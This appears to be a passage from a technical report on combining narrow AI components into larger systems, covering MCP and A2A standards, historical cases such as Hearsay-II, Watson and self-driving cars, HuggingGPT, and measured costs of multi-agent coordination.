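The first check is easier than the second. The notation has an exact grammar, so a narrow program can judge it almost perfectly. No such grammar exists for whether a model captures what a person wanted, so the system needs a language model for the second check. A cluster of purely narrow components can therefore detect errors well where correct output is precisely defined, but much less well elsewhere.

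### Finding the component at fault

To repair a failing system, engineers must know which component to change. In the ten-step chain, about 40% of runs fail. Two or more steps have gone wrong in roughly 21% of those failures, so fixing the first fault often won't be enough.

If the system stores every intermediate result, engineers can search for a fault by checking the middle result first. If it is correct, the first fault is in the second half of the steps; otherwise, it is in the first half. Repeating this on the remaining steps finds the first faulty step out of ten in at most four checks. But someone must judge whether each checked result is correct, which may require an expert in that component's field. The method also assumes that an error stays visible in later results once it appears.

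A combined system can fail even when every component works correctly. The scan reader correctly described the left of the picture, and the scheduler correctly processed the word "left". Testing each program alone would find nothing wrong, because the fault is a mismatch in how the two programs use the word.

### What today's connection standards provide

Two open standards now handle much of the connecting work. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in late 2024 to connect AI applications to tools and data. A supplier runs a server that lists its tools and the input format each accepts. An application reads the list, calls a tool by name and receives a result or a standard error report. A common standard reduces the work of connecting ten applications to a hundred tools from as many as 1,000 separate connectors to 110 implementations, one for each application and each tool.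 The MCP project reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits when it released a new version in July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

Google launched the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol in April 2025 so that one agent can delegate work to another, even when different companies built them. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains the protocol's four basic objects. An agent card describes what an agent can do and how to reach it. A message carries text, files or data. A task tracks a piece of work from submission to an end state, such as completed, failed or rejected, and can pause when the agent needs more information. An artifact is what the task produces. The agent that delegates the work does not see the other's tools, memory or plan.

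A2A has moved beyond trials. More than 150 organisations back it, and Huawei uses it to connect the assistant in its phones' operating system to agents inside other companies' apps.

The two standards cover parts of all five requirements:

| Requirement | MCP | A2A | Left to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared format | standard calls and results | standard cards, messages, tasks and artifacts | whether both sides mean the same thing |
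| Coordinator | a list of tools | a list of skills | splitting the job and choosing a component |
| Common memory | references that applications pass between calls | a history for each task | memory for the system as a whole |
| Errors | standard error reports | failed, rejected and paused states | spotting a wrong answer in the right format |
| Tracing faults | a record of linked calls | an optional extension for tracing | deciding which step was wrong |

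Predoaia and colleagues built their system twice, once with MCP and once with A2A. MCP was simpler, but they had to write their own code to track the conversation and the progress of each task. A2A handled both but made the system considerably more complex. They tested only one pattern of cooperation and present the results as design observations, not a general ranking. MCP has since changed how it handles both tasks and conversations. Its July 2026 version offers an optional extension for long-running tasks, but it removed sessions, so a server no longer has to keep a record of earlier calls. If a tool needs to connect one call to the next, it returns a reference that the model passes back with the next call. This makes servers easier to run at scale but gives the coordinator more to track.

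Neither standard removes the need for judgement. A2A lets an agent pause a task to ask, for example, which Springfield the user meant, and MCP tools can also ask for missing details. But the agent or tool has to detect the ambiguity first. Yuan and colleagues rate A2A's support for checking results as partial and find little or none in MCP. Developers handle what the standards leave out with prompts and custom code, so some of the integration work remains but is harder to see.

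Another gap is in how components settle disagreements. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) uses A2A to carry negotiation and the search for consensus, but notes that the standard defines neither. Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, examined five standards, including MCP and A2A, and found that none had built-in rules for voting or for passing a decision to a human authority. MCP and A2A also lacked a log that would reveal tampering. Developers could add these features to A2A as extensions, but Kang and Diponegoro found that nobody had. Many clusters could manage without them, but a hospital would need them if two of its programs disagreed about whether to operate.

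Tracing has improved more. The Model Context Protocol project's notes on its new version describe tracing a request through the server and whatever the server calls next in one connected record. This gives engineers the stored path they need to search for an error, but it doesn't identify which step was wrong.

The Model Context Protocol project's August 2026 roadmap describes a serious problem for large clusters. A model that connects to a server with a hundred tools must read all their descriptions before it starts, and it tends to choose worse tools as the list grows. The maintainers are working on a design in which a server shows a short list of tools first and reveals more as the conversation narrows. This resembles the two-layer routing in the earlier example, and it will help if the two easier choices are together more reliable than the single difficult one.

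Standards also change. Ghumare reports that almost everything in the A2A guides from 2025, including one he wrote, was wrong in its technical details by August 2026. An agent that supports only the old version cannot call one that supports only the new version. Someone therefore has to maintain a cluster even when none of its components has changed.

### Clune's case against assembling intelligence by hand

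Standards make it easier to connect components that already exist. In 2019 Jeff Clune, then at Uber AI Labs, questioned whether people could assemble general intelligence from parts at all. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, describes a "manual" path to general AI with two phases. Researchers first discover the building blocks of intelligence, then work out how to combine them. He thought most of the field was working on the first phase and rarely mentioned the second, which he called a "Herculean" task. He gave four reasons:

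- **The number of combinations.** Building blocks can fit together in many ways. To take an illustration that is not Clune's, 20 components with three candidate versions each allow 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, different systems, even before anyone varies the connections.
- **Interactions.** A version of a module may work well with some modules and badly with others, so engineers can't choose the best version of each one separately.
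- **Debugging.** A full system might have dozens or hundreds of parts, each a complex learned model whose workings are hard to inspect. When it fails, nobody may be able to tell which part to adjust.
- **Incentives.** Science rewards small teams that publish a few papers a year. Combining all the parts might take a very large team years or decades, on the scale of the Apollo programme.

The most ambitious combinations Clune cited joined about six to thirteen building blocks. Even in those projects, researchers couldn't measure how much each block contributed, let alone test the alternatives. Kurshan (2023) writes in *From Pursuit of the Universal AGI Architecture to Systematic Approach* that separately developed subsystems may also need complete redesigns before they can form part of a general AI.

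Clune preferred an "AI-generating algorithm", which would learn the components, how they fit together and its own training tasks. He pointed to computer vision, where researchers first wrote whole systems by hand, then designed detectors for features such as edges and trained a program to use them. From about 2012 they trained entire systems from data, and these worked better and could handle more kinds of task.

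Clune thought his alternative was more likely than the manual path to reach general AI first, but he was highly uncertain and wrote that either could get there first. He also expected manual methods to produce the more useful systems in the near to middle term. This fits the cluster forecast fairly well, since clusters could be valuable for years without becoming general.

The argument applies only partly to clusters, because many of Clune's building blocks are techniques inside a single learning system, such as attention, which lets a network give some parts of its input more weight than others. Such techniques do nothing useful alone and can interact in subtle ways during training. A cluster's components are finished programs that work by themselves, and engineers can limit how they interact. Clune's points about debugging and the number of combinations apply better to clusters than his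 point about interactions.

### Three ways to make assembly easier

Standard interfaces are the best answer to Clune's fourth reason. If thousands of teams follow the same standard, each can publish a component without joining a huge central project. The spread of MCP suggests that developers will adopt a shared standard when it helps their own products. Standards also reduce the number of ways components can connect. However, they specify the form of a component's output, not everything about how the component behaves. An updated translator could return text in the same format but in a more formal style, and a program that detects angry customers might then miss them.

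Developers could also train the coordinator to learn from experience which combinations work. There is a precedent in the middle stage of Clune's history of computer vision, when people designed the feature detectors and a learning program worked out how to use them. Training needs examples, though. Trying each of the 6,840 ordered chains of three from 20 components just ten times would take 68,400 runs, and somebody would have to judge the results. A learned coordinator can narrow the search by generalising from similar tasks, but it has no similar results to generalise from when a task is unlike any in its training.

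Joint training goes further by training the components end to end. For neural networks, the training method estimates how a small change to each internal setting would affect the final error, then adjusts all the settings at once. This largely avoids having to find the faulty component, because every component receives a correction. But the method needs access to each component's internal settings, so it can't adjust another company's agent that exposes only its card and results. It also can't directly correct a scheduler made of fixed rules.

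Joint training also makes the result less like a cluster. Components that adapt to one another may stop working well alone, and engineers may no longer be able to replace one without retraining the rest. Of the three approaches, standard interfaces best preserve the separate, replaceable components that distinguish a cluster.

### Gains and losses from combining abilities

Whether a particular combination of systems is worthwhile has to be tested. In *Modeling Progress in AI*, Brundage (2015) pointed out that having an impressive language system and an impressive vision system doesn't mean anyone can combine them to do a customer service job that needs both. He suggested that forecasts should model the ease of integration separately from progress in each ability.

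Brundage's proposal draws on research on human intelligence, in which psychologists have modelled mental abilities as strengthening one another. For AI systems, he suggested also allowing for negative interactions, in which combining abilities causes a loss.

Suppose a shop wants a machine that talks to customers and recognises the products they bring in. Tested separately, its speech program scores 90 out of 100 and its vision program scores 85. When the two are combined, the speech score rises to 94 because the machine can see which product the customer means. The vision score falls to 75 because the programs share a processor and the machine has to answer quickly. If the job requires at least 80 on both, the combined machine fails even though each program passed on its own.

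Brundage suggested this as a direction for research and did not supply measurements. Measuring the effects would be a large task, because twenty abilities have 380 possible effects of one on another. Each direction counts separately, since speech may help vision without vision helping speech. The total also excludes effects that appear only when three or more abilities interact.

He thought integration was especially important for forecasts about jobs, because employers often hire one person for several abilities. A waiter, for example, serves food and talks to customers. A robot that can carry plates and a program that can hold a conversation would not replace the waiter unless the combined machine could do both at once, in a busy room, without dropping anything.

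## What combined systems achieved before large language models

Brundage had no measurements of what happens when engineers combine abilities, but some earlier projects kept careful records, including a speech-understanding program from the 1970s, IBM's quiz-playing Watson and self-driving cars. These three test whether joined systems can do what their components cannot, and they give some evidence about what happens when a combined system moves to a new field.

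### Hearsay-II and Harpy

In 1971 DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, began a five-year programme to make computers understand connected speech, which has no pauses between words. A system had to handle a vocabulary of 1,000 words and misunderstand fewer than 10% of sentences. Carnegie Mellon University's main entry was Hearsay-II, the blackboard system, which interpreted spoken requests to search a collection of documents.

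In *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues describe the system's separate programs, which they called knowledge sources. These programs measured the sound, classified short segments of it, proposed words, joined words into phrases and predicted words that the others had missed. They posted each guess on the blackboard with a time span and a credibility rating.

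The word-proposing stage found only about 75% of the words a person had said, and it ranked each correct word around fourth or fifth among some 20 wrong ones. Test sentences averaged seven words, so if its misses were independent, it would have found every word in only about 13% of sentences (0.75⁷). The whole system got 81% of sentences right word for word and 91% right in meaning, because grammar and neighbouring words ruled out most of the wrong guesses. This is good evidence that combining the stages added ability, although the final test used only 23 sentences from one speaker, so the true rate of misunderstanding could plausibly have been anywhere from about 1% to 28%.

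The coordinator also affected accuracy and speed. In one experiment, the system made a mistake in 29% of sentences when the coordinator ran the most promising steps first. When the coordinator ran every available step in no particular order, the system made a mistake in 48% of sentences and took more than twice as long.

But combining the parts did not guarantee better results. The first complete version, in January 1976, got more than 90% of sentences wrong with a vocabulary of only 250 words. The team kept the framework but substantially changed the set of knowledge sources, and had the accurate version running by September.

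The best system in the programme, Harpy, was more unified than Hearsay-II, which also came from Carnegie Mellon. Harpy measured and segmented sound with the same programs, but a compiler merged its grammar, the pronunciation of each word and the rules for how sounds change between words into a single network of 15,000 nodes. Every path through the network represented an allowed sentence, and Harpy searched for the path that best matched the sound.

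| | Hearsay-II | Harpy |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the language knowledge | separate programs | one network |
| Sentences misunderstood, simpler grammar | 9% | 5% |
| Million instructions per second of speech | 85 | 28 |

Erman and colleagues consider these results directly comparable because the two systems had the same tasks and test data. Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* gives a worse figure for Hearsay-II, 16% on about 100 sentences, so the gap may have been wider than the table shows.

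Harpy's efficiency let it keep unlikely-looking interpretations for longer, so it was less likely to discard the right one. Erman and colleagues also note that Harpy had better rules for the joins between words and had been debugged much more. Hearsay-II could have used the same rules, so that advantage didn't depend on Harpy's design, but the extra debugging was partly a result of the design because tests on Harpy used fewer resources. The comparison therefore favours the unified system, but it doesn't prove that Hearsay-II scored lower only because it used separate components.

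According to the abstract of *The Harpy speech recognition system*, Harpy's design came from a systematic comparison of two earlier systems: Hearsay-I, which kept its knowledge in separate procedures, and Dragon, which put it in one network. Reddy estimated that designing a speech system involved 10 to 15 decisions with three to ten options each, giving between a million and 100 million possible designs. Developers could judge each choice only within a complete system, so the Carnegie Mellon group built several "throw-away" systems to learn from. Their experience supports Clune's later argument about the number of combinations and the interactions between parts.

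Other researchers adapted the Hearsay-II framework to analyse protein crystals, interpret images and plan errands. They reused mainly the blackboard and the method of scheduling work, because programs written to recognise speech were no use for these tasks. The shared core was about 300 pages of code. The Hearsay-II team also wrote about 40 knowledge sources, typically 30 pages each, for a total of roughly 1,200 pages. By this rough measure, about four-fifths of the work was specific to speech. The framework itself sometimes needed changes too. The planning version, for example, divided the blackboard into five sections for different kinds of decision.

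### How Watson answered a question

IBM built Watson to play *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz with clues on almost any subject. A wrong answer costs money, so before pressing the buzzer a player has to judge how likely their answer is to be right. Ferrucci (2013), who led the project, recalls that his team worked for almost four years before Watson beat two human champions in January 2011.

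IBM already had a question-answering program, PIQUANT, which a team of four had developed over six years. It was among the best at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a US government evaluation, but it got fewer than 15% of *Jeopardy!* clues right. In *Building Watson*, Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010) describe spending months adding published techniques to a conventional question-answering pipeline, with little effect. They found it hard to move a technique from the system it had been tested in to another and get comparable results. In late 2007 they adopted a new design, DeepQA, in which many programs propose and test answers in parallel and none has to be right every time.

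One of their examples is the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974". DeepQA handles it in five stages:

1. **Question analysis.** Language programs parse the clue and work out that it asks for someone who received a pardon.
2. **Candidate answers.** Search programs look through a stored collection of encyclopedias, news articles and other texts. Further programs extract several hundred possible answers, including Nixon and Ford.
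3. **Evidence.** The system searches again with each candidate added to the clue. For Nixon, it finds the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974."
4. **Scoring.** About 50 programs rate the evidence in different ways. One counts the words that the sentence shares with the clue, and another looks for long matching sequences. Nixon and Ford get nearly the same scores on both, because both names are in the sentence. A third program compares who did what to whom, and gives Nixon the higher score.
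5. **Ranking.** The system merges different names for the same answer, such as "Nixon" and "Richard Nixon", and combines each candidate's scores into one estimate of how likely it is to be right. If the best estimate is high enough, Watson presses the buzzer.

Murdock and Tesauro, in *Statistical Approaches to Question Answering in Watson*, give the formula for the last stage. The system multiplies each evidence score by a weight, adds the results and an offset to get a total *E*, and converts it to a probability:

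confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−*E*))

As an invented example, suppose the weights for the three scorers are 1, 1 and 4, and the offset is −4. If Nixon scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, *E* is 1.3 and the confidence is about 79%. If Ford scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, *E* is −1.9 and the confidence is about 13%. The first two scores are the same for both men, so the whole difference comes from the third, more heavily weighted scorer. IBM learned the real weights from 25,000 old clues with known answers. The team also tried neural networks and other methods for this stage, but the simple formula consistently worked best.

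### What the combination was worth

In the IBM team's tests, Watson attempted the 70% of clues it was most confident about. It got about 70% of these right at the end of 2008 and about 85% in 2010. Winning human players typically answered 40% to 50% of clues and got 85% to 95% of those right. The team also cut the time per clue from about two hours on one processor to three to five seconds by spreading the work over some 2,500 processor cores.

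To make this progress, the team had run more than 5,500 experiments by 2010, each averaging about 2,000 hours of processor time, for a total of about 11 million hours. The rise in precision came from better components as well as better ways of combining them.

Removing components gives a more direct measure of what each contributed. In *Tools and Methods for Building Watson*, Brown, Epstein and colleagues (2013) tested versions of Watson on 3,508 unseen clues, requiring an answer to every one. The full system got 71.1% right. With all 50 of its evidence scorers removed, it got 50.0%, so the scorers together added about 21 percentage points.

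Removing any one of the 50 scorers lowered accuracy by less than one point. Brown and colleagues compare the system to a suspension bridge that can lose any one cable. Sixteen of the scorers, for example, checked whether an answer was the right type of thing, such as a city when the clue asked for a city. Removing all 16 lowered accuracy by nearly five points, but restoring only the best one recovered three, so the other 15 added only about two. Many scorers that made little difference to the full system raised accuracy by two to five points when the team added them to a much simpler version.

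These tests support the claim that combining components helps, but only part of the gain they measure is the kind that defines a cluster. The scorers mostly work as an ensemble, judging the same candidates in different ways. The chain from question analysis to search to ranking is more like a cluster, because a search engine alone returns documents, not an answer. Brown and colleagues could not run some removal tests because the system could not answer questions without certain components.

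### Watson in new fields

In 2008 IBM and Carnegie Mellon first tried Watson's DeepQA system on a related task, the TREC questions, which are simpler in form than *Jeopardy!* clues. Without changes, it got about 35% right. The researchers then added components from PIQUANT and OpenEphyra, an open-source program for the same kind of question, and retrained the final ranking on TREC questions. Accuracy rose above 60%, while each of the original programs had scored below 50%.

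The new task was similar to the old one, and the researchers found and integrated the new components in only a few weeks. The two sets of components did not have to use the same categories of answer. In a second trial in 2010, accuracy rose from 51% to 67%.

Medicine was much harder. *Watson* (Ferrucci, Levas and colleagues, 2013) set out a plan to turn DeepQA into a system that would help doctors weigh evidence and make clinical decisions. But according to Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, the treatment advice in IBM's cancer product, Watson for Oncology, came entirely from human trainers, who laboriously entered how doctors should treat patients with particular characteristics. The system did not derive this advice from its own analysis of medical data. After nearly six years of development, IBM was still working towards covering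 12 types of cancer.

BigDATAwire (2021) reported that one cancer clinic spent $62 million developing a system with IBM and did not see the major effect IBM had promised. Mark Kris, who led the work with Watson at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, said that a study's main point may not be the detail that changes how doctors treat patients. A program that extracts the main findings can therefore miss that detail. By July 2021, Watson had neither transformed industries nor made IBM rich, and the company had settled for a more modest plan, according to *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson* (Lohr, 2021).

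The contrast with TREC suggests one reason. DeepQA's ranking stage needs thousands of questions with agreed answers, which old quiz programmes and TREC could supply. Cancer treatment has no comparable set of answers. Doctors may disagree about the best option, results can take years, and nobody sees how the same patient would have done on another treatment. New medical components would not have solved this, because the coordinator would still have needed agreed answers to learn how much weight to give each one.

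Products also fail for commercial reasons, and IBM's advertising had raised expectations very high. The medical venture is therefore weaker evidence about combining systems than the TREC trials, which measured accuracy before and after each change.

### Self-driving cars

For years most developers of self-driving cars divided the job among four main modules. Perception turns readings from cameras, radar and laser sensors into a list of nearby objects, with the position, speed and type of each. Prediction estimates where those objects will go, planning chooses a path for the car, and control turns that path into steering, acceleration and braking. Together the modules can drive a car, which none of them can do alone.

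The weakness is that modules can discard information that later modules need. A perception module might assign a 55% probability that an object is a pedestrian and 45% that it is a bicycle. If it outputs only the label "pedestrian", the prediction module receives no information about how uncertain that label is. Later modules usually cannot check the label against the camera images.

A crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows how serious this can be. An Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. But the software kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. As a result, it did not work out in time that she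 was crossing in front of the car. The investigators gave the safety driver's inattention as the immediate cause, but they also criticised the software's design and Uber's safety practices.

When developers train each module of a self-driving car separately, each module's goal only approximates good driving. A standard perception score might penalise missing a parked car on a side street as heavily as missing a child in front of the bumper. End-to-end training optimises all the modules together for the car's final path, so missing the child counts for far more. It also lets modules pass each other richer information than a list of labels.

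A system can keep separate modules even when they are trained together. UniAD, a self-driving research system published in 2023 by a group led by Shanghai AI Laboratory, has separate parts for tracking objects, mapping the road, predicting motion and planning. Its developers trained these parts together and let them exchange internal representations. In their tests, the system planned better paths with the tracking, mapping and prediction tasks than without them.

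Companies have also moved toward end-to-end learning. In early 2024 Tesla replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for driving on city streets with one neural network, trained end to end on video. The British company Wayve has used end-to-end learning since its early years. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, described a mixed design in December 2025. Waymo trains one large model end to end, but the model still produces an explicit description of objects and the road, and separate software checks the planned path. In January 2026 Nvidia presented a system for Mercedes-Benz cars that runs an end-to-end model and uses a conventional modular one as a safety check.

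Waymo's analysis of 127 million driverless miles, up to September 2025, found about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than expected from human drivers in the same places. That figure covers the whole system over years in which its design changed, so it doesn't measure how much modules or joint training each contributed.

Adapting a combined system to new conditions has taken a lot of work, even within driving. Waymo maps and tests each new city before it carries passengers without a driver there. It also tried to adapt its system to lorries, then put that project aside in 2023 to concentrate on taxis. This was partly a business decision, but lorries also take longer to stop, bend in the middle and need sensors in different places.

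### Gains within a field and work between fields

In all three cases the combined system did something that its components could not do alone, and in two of them the developers measured how much particular parts of the design contributed. When the systems were applied to new tasks, the frameworks and methods carried over fairly well, but most of the specialised knowledge did not, and people had to supply new components, training data and tests. The amount of work depended on how different the new task was from the original. Adapting DeepQA to another set of factual questions took a few weeks, whereas years of effort in cancer care produced a product that depended on hand-entered advice.

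This is a problem for the super-cluster forecast, which depends on new fields costing less to add as the system grows. The rough count of Hearsay-II's code suggests that a shared framework accounts for a fifth of the first cluster's cost. If so, each later cluster would cost 80% as much as the first, even if it reused the framework for free. Ten clusters would cost about 8.2 times as much as one, not counting the cost of connecting them.

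In these cases, designs also became more unified as developers learned more about the task. Harpy beat Hearsay-II on a task with a small vocabulary and a fixed grammar, and carmakers have replaced hand-written connections with learned ones. Erman and colleagues expected something like this, arguing that a flexible set of separate programs is most useful while nobody knows a good method, and that once developers find one they can build it into a faster, more specialised system. On that view, clusters could well come first in a field and then be replaced by single systems. Watson is a different case, since general-purpose models have overtaken it without a specialised pipeline for quiz questions.

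Three cases cannot establish a general rule. All three are famous, and projects that combined programs without any benefit are much less likely to leave detailed records, so the sample probably overstates how often combination works. The evidence of difficulties with transfer comes from a handful of attempts, and the largest, in medicine, had commercial as well as technical problems.

The systems are also imperfect examples of clusters. Developers wrote most of Hearsay-II's knowledge sources, many of Watson's scorers and most driving modules specifically for the system they were part of, and few would be useful elsewhere. Components that work independently might be easier to move to a new field, but they might also fit together less well. Nobody in these projects tried to connect clusters from several fields, so they give no direct evidence about super-clusters.

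Their coordinators were also narrow. Hearsay-II's scheduler could rank guesses about speech, and Watson's ranking formula could weigh only the kinds of evidence in its training data. Neither could work out when to use an unfamiliar program from a description of it. A coordinator with that ability might reduce the work of adapting a system to a new field, but medicine would still lack an answer key.

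## Language models as coordinators of specialised systems

Unlike the coordinators of Hearsay-II and Watson, a large language model can read a plain-English description of a component it has never used and often work out when to call it. From 2023, developers used this ability to make language models coordinate composite systems. The model reads a request, divides it into steps, picks a specialised model or program for each step, and combines the outputs into an answer.

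### One request through HuggingGPT

*HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) presented an early example. The system connected ChatGPT, which then handled only text, to Hugging Face, a website where developers share trained models. These models supplied the vision, image generation and speech that ChatGPT lacked.

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a boy and asks for a new picture of a girl reading a book in the same pose, followed by a spoken description of it. HuggingGPT handles the request in four stages:

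1. **Planning.** ChatGPT receives the request with a list of permitted task types, a few worked examples and a strict format for its reply. It plans six tasks: detect the boy's pose, generate the new picture from the pose and the text, classify the picture, detect the objects in it, write a caption and turn the description into speech. The plan records which tasks depend on which.
2. **Choosing models.** For each task, ordinary software discards models of the wrong type and ranks the rest by number of downloads. ChatGPT reads the descriptions of the most popular few and picks one.
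3. **Running the models.** The picture generator needs the detected pose, which does not exist when ChatGPT writes the plan. The plan therefore contains a placeholder, which the software replaces with the real file once the pose detector has finished. Tasks that don't depend on each other run at the same time.
4. **Answering.** ChatGPT reads all the results and writes a reply.

Adding a model to this system took very little work, because ChatGPT needed only a description of the model. But ChatGPT had to choose from the list of task types, so a developer still had to extend the list for each new kind of task.

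Human experts judged the system on 130 requests with three different language models as coordinator. They recorded whether each plan could run, whether it made sense for the request and whether the user got what they asked for.

| Coordinator | Plan could run | Plan made sense | Request fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-13B | 51% | 32% | 7% |
| Vicuna-13B | 79% | 58% | 16% |
| GPT-3.5 | 91% | 78% | 63% |

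All three coordinators could use the same specialists, so the differences come from the coordinators. Coordination may also explain most of GPT-3.5's remaining failures. Its plans were good 78% of the time, and its choice of models made sense 84% of the time. If the two were independent, both would happen in about 66% of requests (0.78 × 0.84), close to the 63% that succeeded.

The planners were weaker on harder requests. Experts wrote correct plans for 46 complex requests. GPT-3.5 matched 18% of the plans that were simple sequences and 21% of those with branches, while GPT-4 matched 41% and 58%. Shen and colleagues also acknowledged that repeated calls to the language model made the system slow, that the model sometimes failed to follow the required format, and that the descriptions of many components would not fit in its input.

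These results describe models from 2023. General-purpose models can now process images and speech directly, so one model can do much of the work that took six tasks in this request.

### Compound AI systems

Developers soon had a general name for such designs, compound AI systems. Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024) argued in a Berkeley AI research laboratory blog article, *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, that the best AI results increasingly came from systems with several components instead of from single models. The term covers even several calls to the same model. A language model that drafts a program, runs it through a testing tool and revises the draft is a compound system, though nearly all its breadth comes from one general-purpose model. The success of compound systems is therefore evidence for combining components in general, but it supports the cluster forecast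 only where those components are narrow.

Zaharia and colleagues expected compound systems to remain the best way to get results, even though they saw no clear end to improvements in models. They cited self-driving cars as a field that had also come to rely on compound systems. Carmakers have since moved towards training the whole system end to end, which makes the comparison much weaker.

### Societies of small specialists

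HuggingGPT used a large general model to coordinate narrow ones. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, by Belova, Kansal and colleagues at Princeton (2026), proposes replacing the large model with many small language models that work together in a "society", each better than human experts in one field. The group calls each member a "domain-specific superintelligence".

A question about diabetic kidney disease would go first to an orchestrator, a small language model trained broadly across medicine. It would prompt the user to clarify anything ambiguous, then divide the question among specialist systems for diabetes, kidneys, the heart and drugs. The drug system would run after the kidney system, because it needs the kidney results to assess whether a medicine is safe. The specialist systems could also query one another. A final stage would look for contradictions and check the answer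 against clinical guidelines, preferably with programs other than the model that wrote it.

Each specialist would learn from a knowledge graph, which is a network of linked facts. One link might record that a drug acts on a protein, and another that a disease raises the level of that protein. Software follows these links to generate questions that a model can answer only by joining several facts. The small model trains on these questions and is rewarded when its reasoning follows the correct links.

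Belova and colleagues report good results for single specialists. A medical model with 32 billion parameters (the internal settings that training adjusts), trained on about 24,000 such questions, beat larger general models on a test of 3,675 questions from 15 areas of medicine. A model with 14 billion parameters, trained to combine up to three facts, also answered questions that needed four or five. On the hardest questions it beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, two general models that OpenAI and Google have since replaced.

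The society is still a proposal. Belova and colleagues cite other groups' work as evidence that coordination helps, such as a router that raised performance by 1.8% to 8.2% by sending tasks to models of suitable size. They list integration and coordination as the main risks of their approach, and disclose that they have applied for patents on parts of the method.

Their case is largely that smaller models need less computing and energy. They estimate that a model with up to 13 billion parameters takes 10 to 100 times less computing to train than one with hundreds of billions. They give the example of an 8-billion-parameter model on a laptop chip, which uses about 3 joules, or less than a thousandth of a watt-hour, to answer a short prompt. A long query to DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, uses about 29 watt-hours.

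Belova and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures, which would suggest a more than 30,000-fold saving, because the tasks are so different. The short prompt has 64 tokens (words or word fragments), while the long query has 10,000 tokens of input and 1,500 of output. The same long query to the same model takes only about 7 watt-hours on Microsoft's servers, so three-quarters of the energy can be saved without any specialisation. A society would also use energy for the orchestrator, messages between specialists and the final check.

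They suggest choosing models by a formula:

value = performance in the field / (energy + λ × cost)

Here λ sets the weight given to cost. In an invented example, a specialist that scores 80 with a total burden of 10 has a value of 8, and a generalist that scores 95 with a burden of 50 has a value of 1.9. A poor model that scores 40 with a burden of 4 has a value of 10, higher than both. The formula therefore needs a minimum score to be useful. The proposal requires expert-level performance, but the formula omits that requirement.

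Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues, most of them at Nvidia, made a more modest argument in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025). They observed that most of an agent's calls to its language model are narrow and repetitive, such as choosing a tool or filling in a form. A model small enough to run on a consumer device can handle many of these calls, leaving only the rest to the large model. They estimated that the small model would cost 10 to 30 times less to run, and that small models could take over about 40% to 70% of the calls in three open-source agents.

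If 60% of calls went to a model that cost one-twentieth as much, and all calls were the same length, the total bill would fall by 57%. Extra retries would reduce the saving. The percentages are also estimates of what small models could do, not results from agents that made the switch.

In both proposals, the specialist models come after the general ones. Belcak and colleagues advise developers to run an agent with a large model first, record its calls, sort them by type and train a small model on each type. Belova and colleagues suggest adapting existing small general-purpose models, such as Microsoft's Phi or Meta's Llama. The resulting systems might well look like clusters, but developers would build them by narrowing general models, which is the reverse of the forecast.

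### What coordination costs

A society of specialists is worthwhile only if the specialists' advantage exceeds the overhead of coordinating them. The best controlled measurement of that overhead comes from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Google and MIT. They tested nine language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, both as single agents and as teams. They ran 260 combinations in all, keeping the tools, instructions and total computing budget the same.

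The researchers tried four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents worked alone and a program joined their answers without comparing them. In a decentralised team, the agents discussed the task until they agreed. A centralised team had a coordinator that assigned work and checked it, and a hybrid team had both a coordinator and direct discussion.

| Tasks | Single agent's success | Best team | Worst team |
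|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | centralised, 63.1% | independent, about 55% |
| Web research | 31.8% | decentralised, 34.7% | independent, about 21% |
| Office work | 62.9% | decentralised, 66.4% | independent, about 56% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | independent, 35.0% | centralised, 27.8% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | hybrid, 51.1% | independent, 44.4% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | hybrid, 34.6% | independent, 17.0% |

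Teams of agents did 80.8% better than a single agent in finance and up to 70% worse in Minecraft. Averaged over everything, they did 0.3% worse.

Financial analysis suits a team because one agent can read company filings while another follows news about regulation and a third looks at operations. The Minecraft tasks do not divide in this way. To build a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team had one agent look up the recipe, another check the inventory and a third do the crafting. Looking up the recipe was instant and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent did necessary work.

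The extra discussion also left fewer tokens for each turn. A single agent took about 7 turns per task and a centralised team about 28. Each trial had an average budget of 4,800 tokens, so the average turn shrank from roughly 670 tokens to 170. Kim and colleagues conclude that, on a fixed budget, teams of more than three or four agents leave each agent too few tokens to reason well. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent at about eight agents, although total use kept rising. Low token use per agent doesn't establish that eight agents build the best application.

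Kim and colleagues also measured how errors spread. They used records of each run to estimate how much extra work arose from failures between agents. By this measure, independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams. These figures describe extra work, not the number of wrong answers, which differed much less. Independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2. Centralised teams failed about as often as single agents, although the coordinator's checks reduced some kinds of mistake, such as forgetting a fact from earlier in the task.

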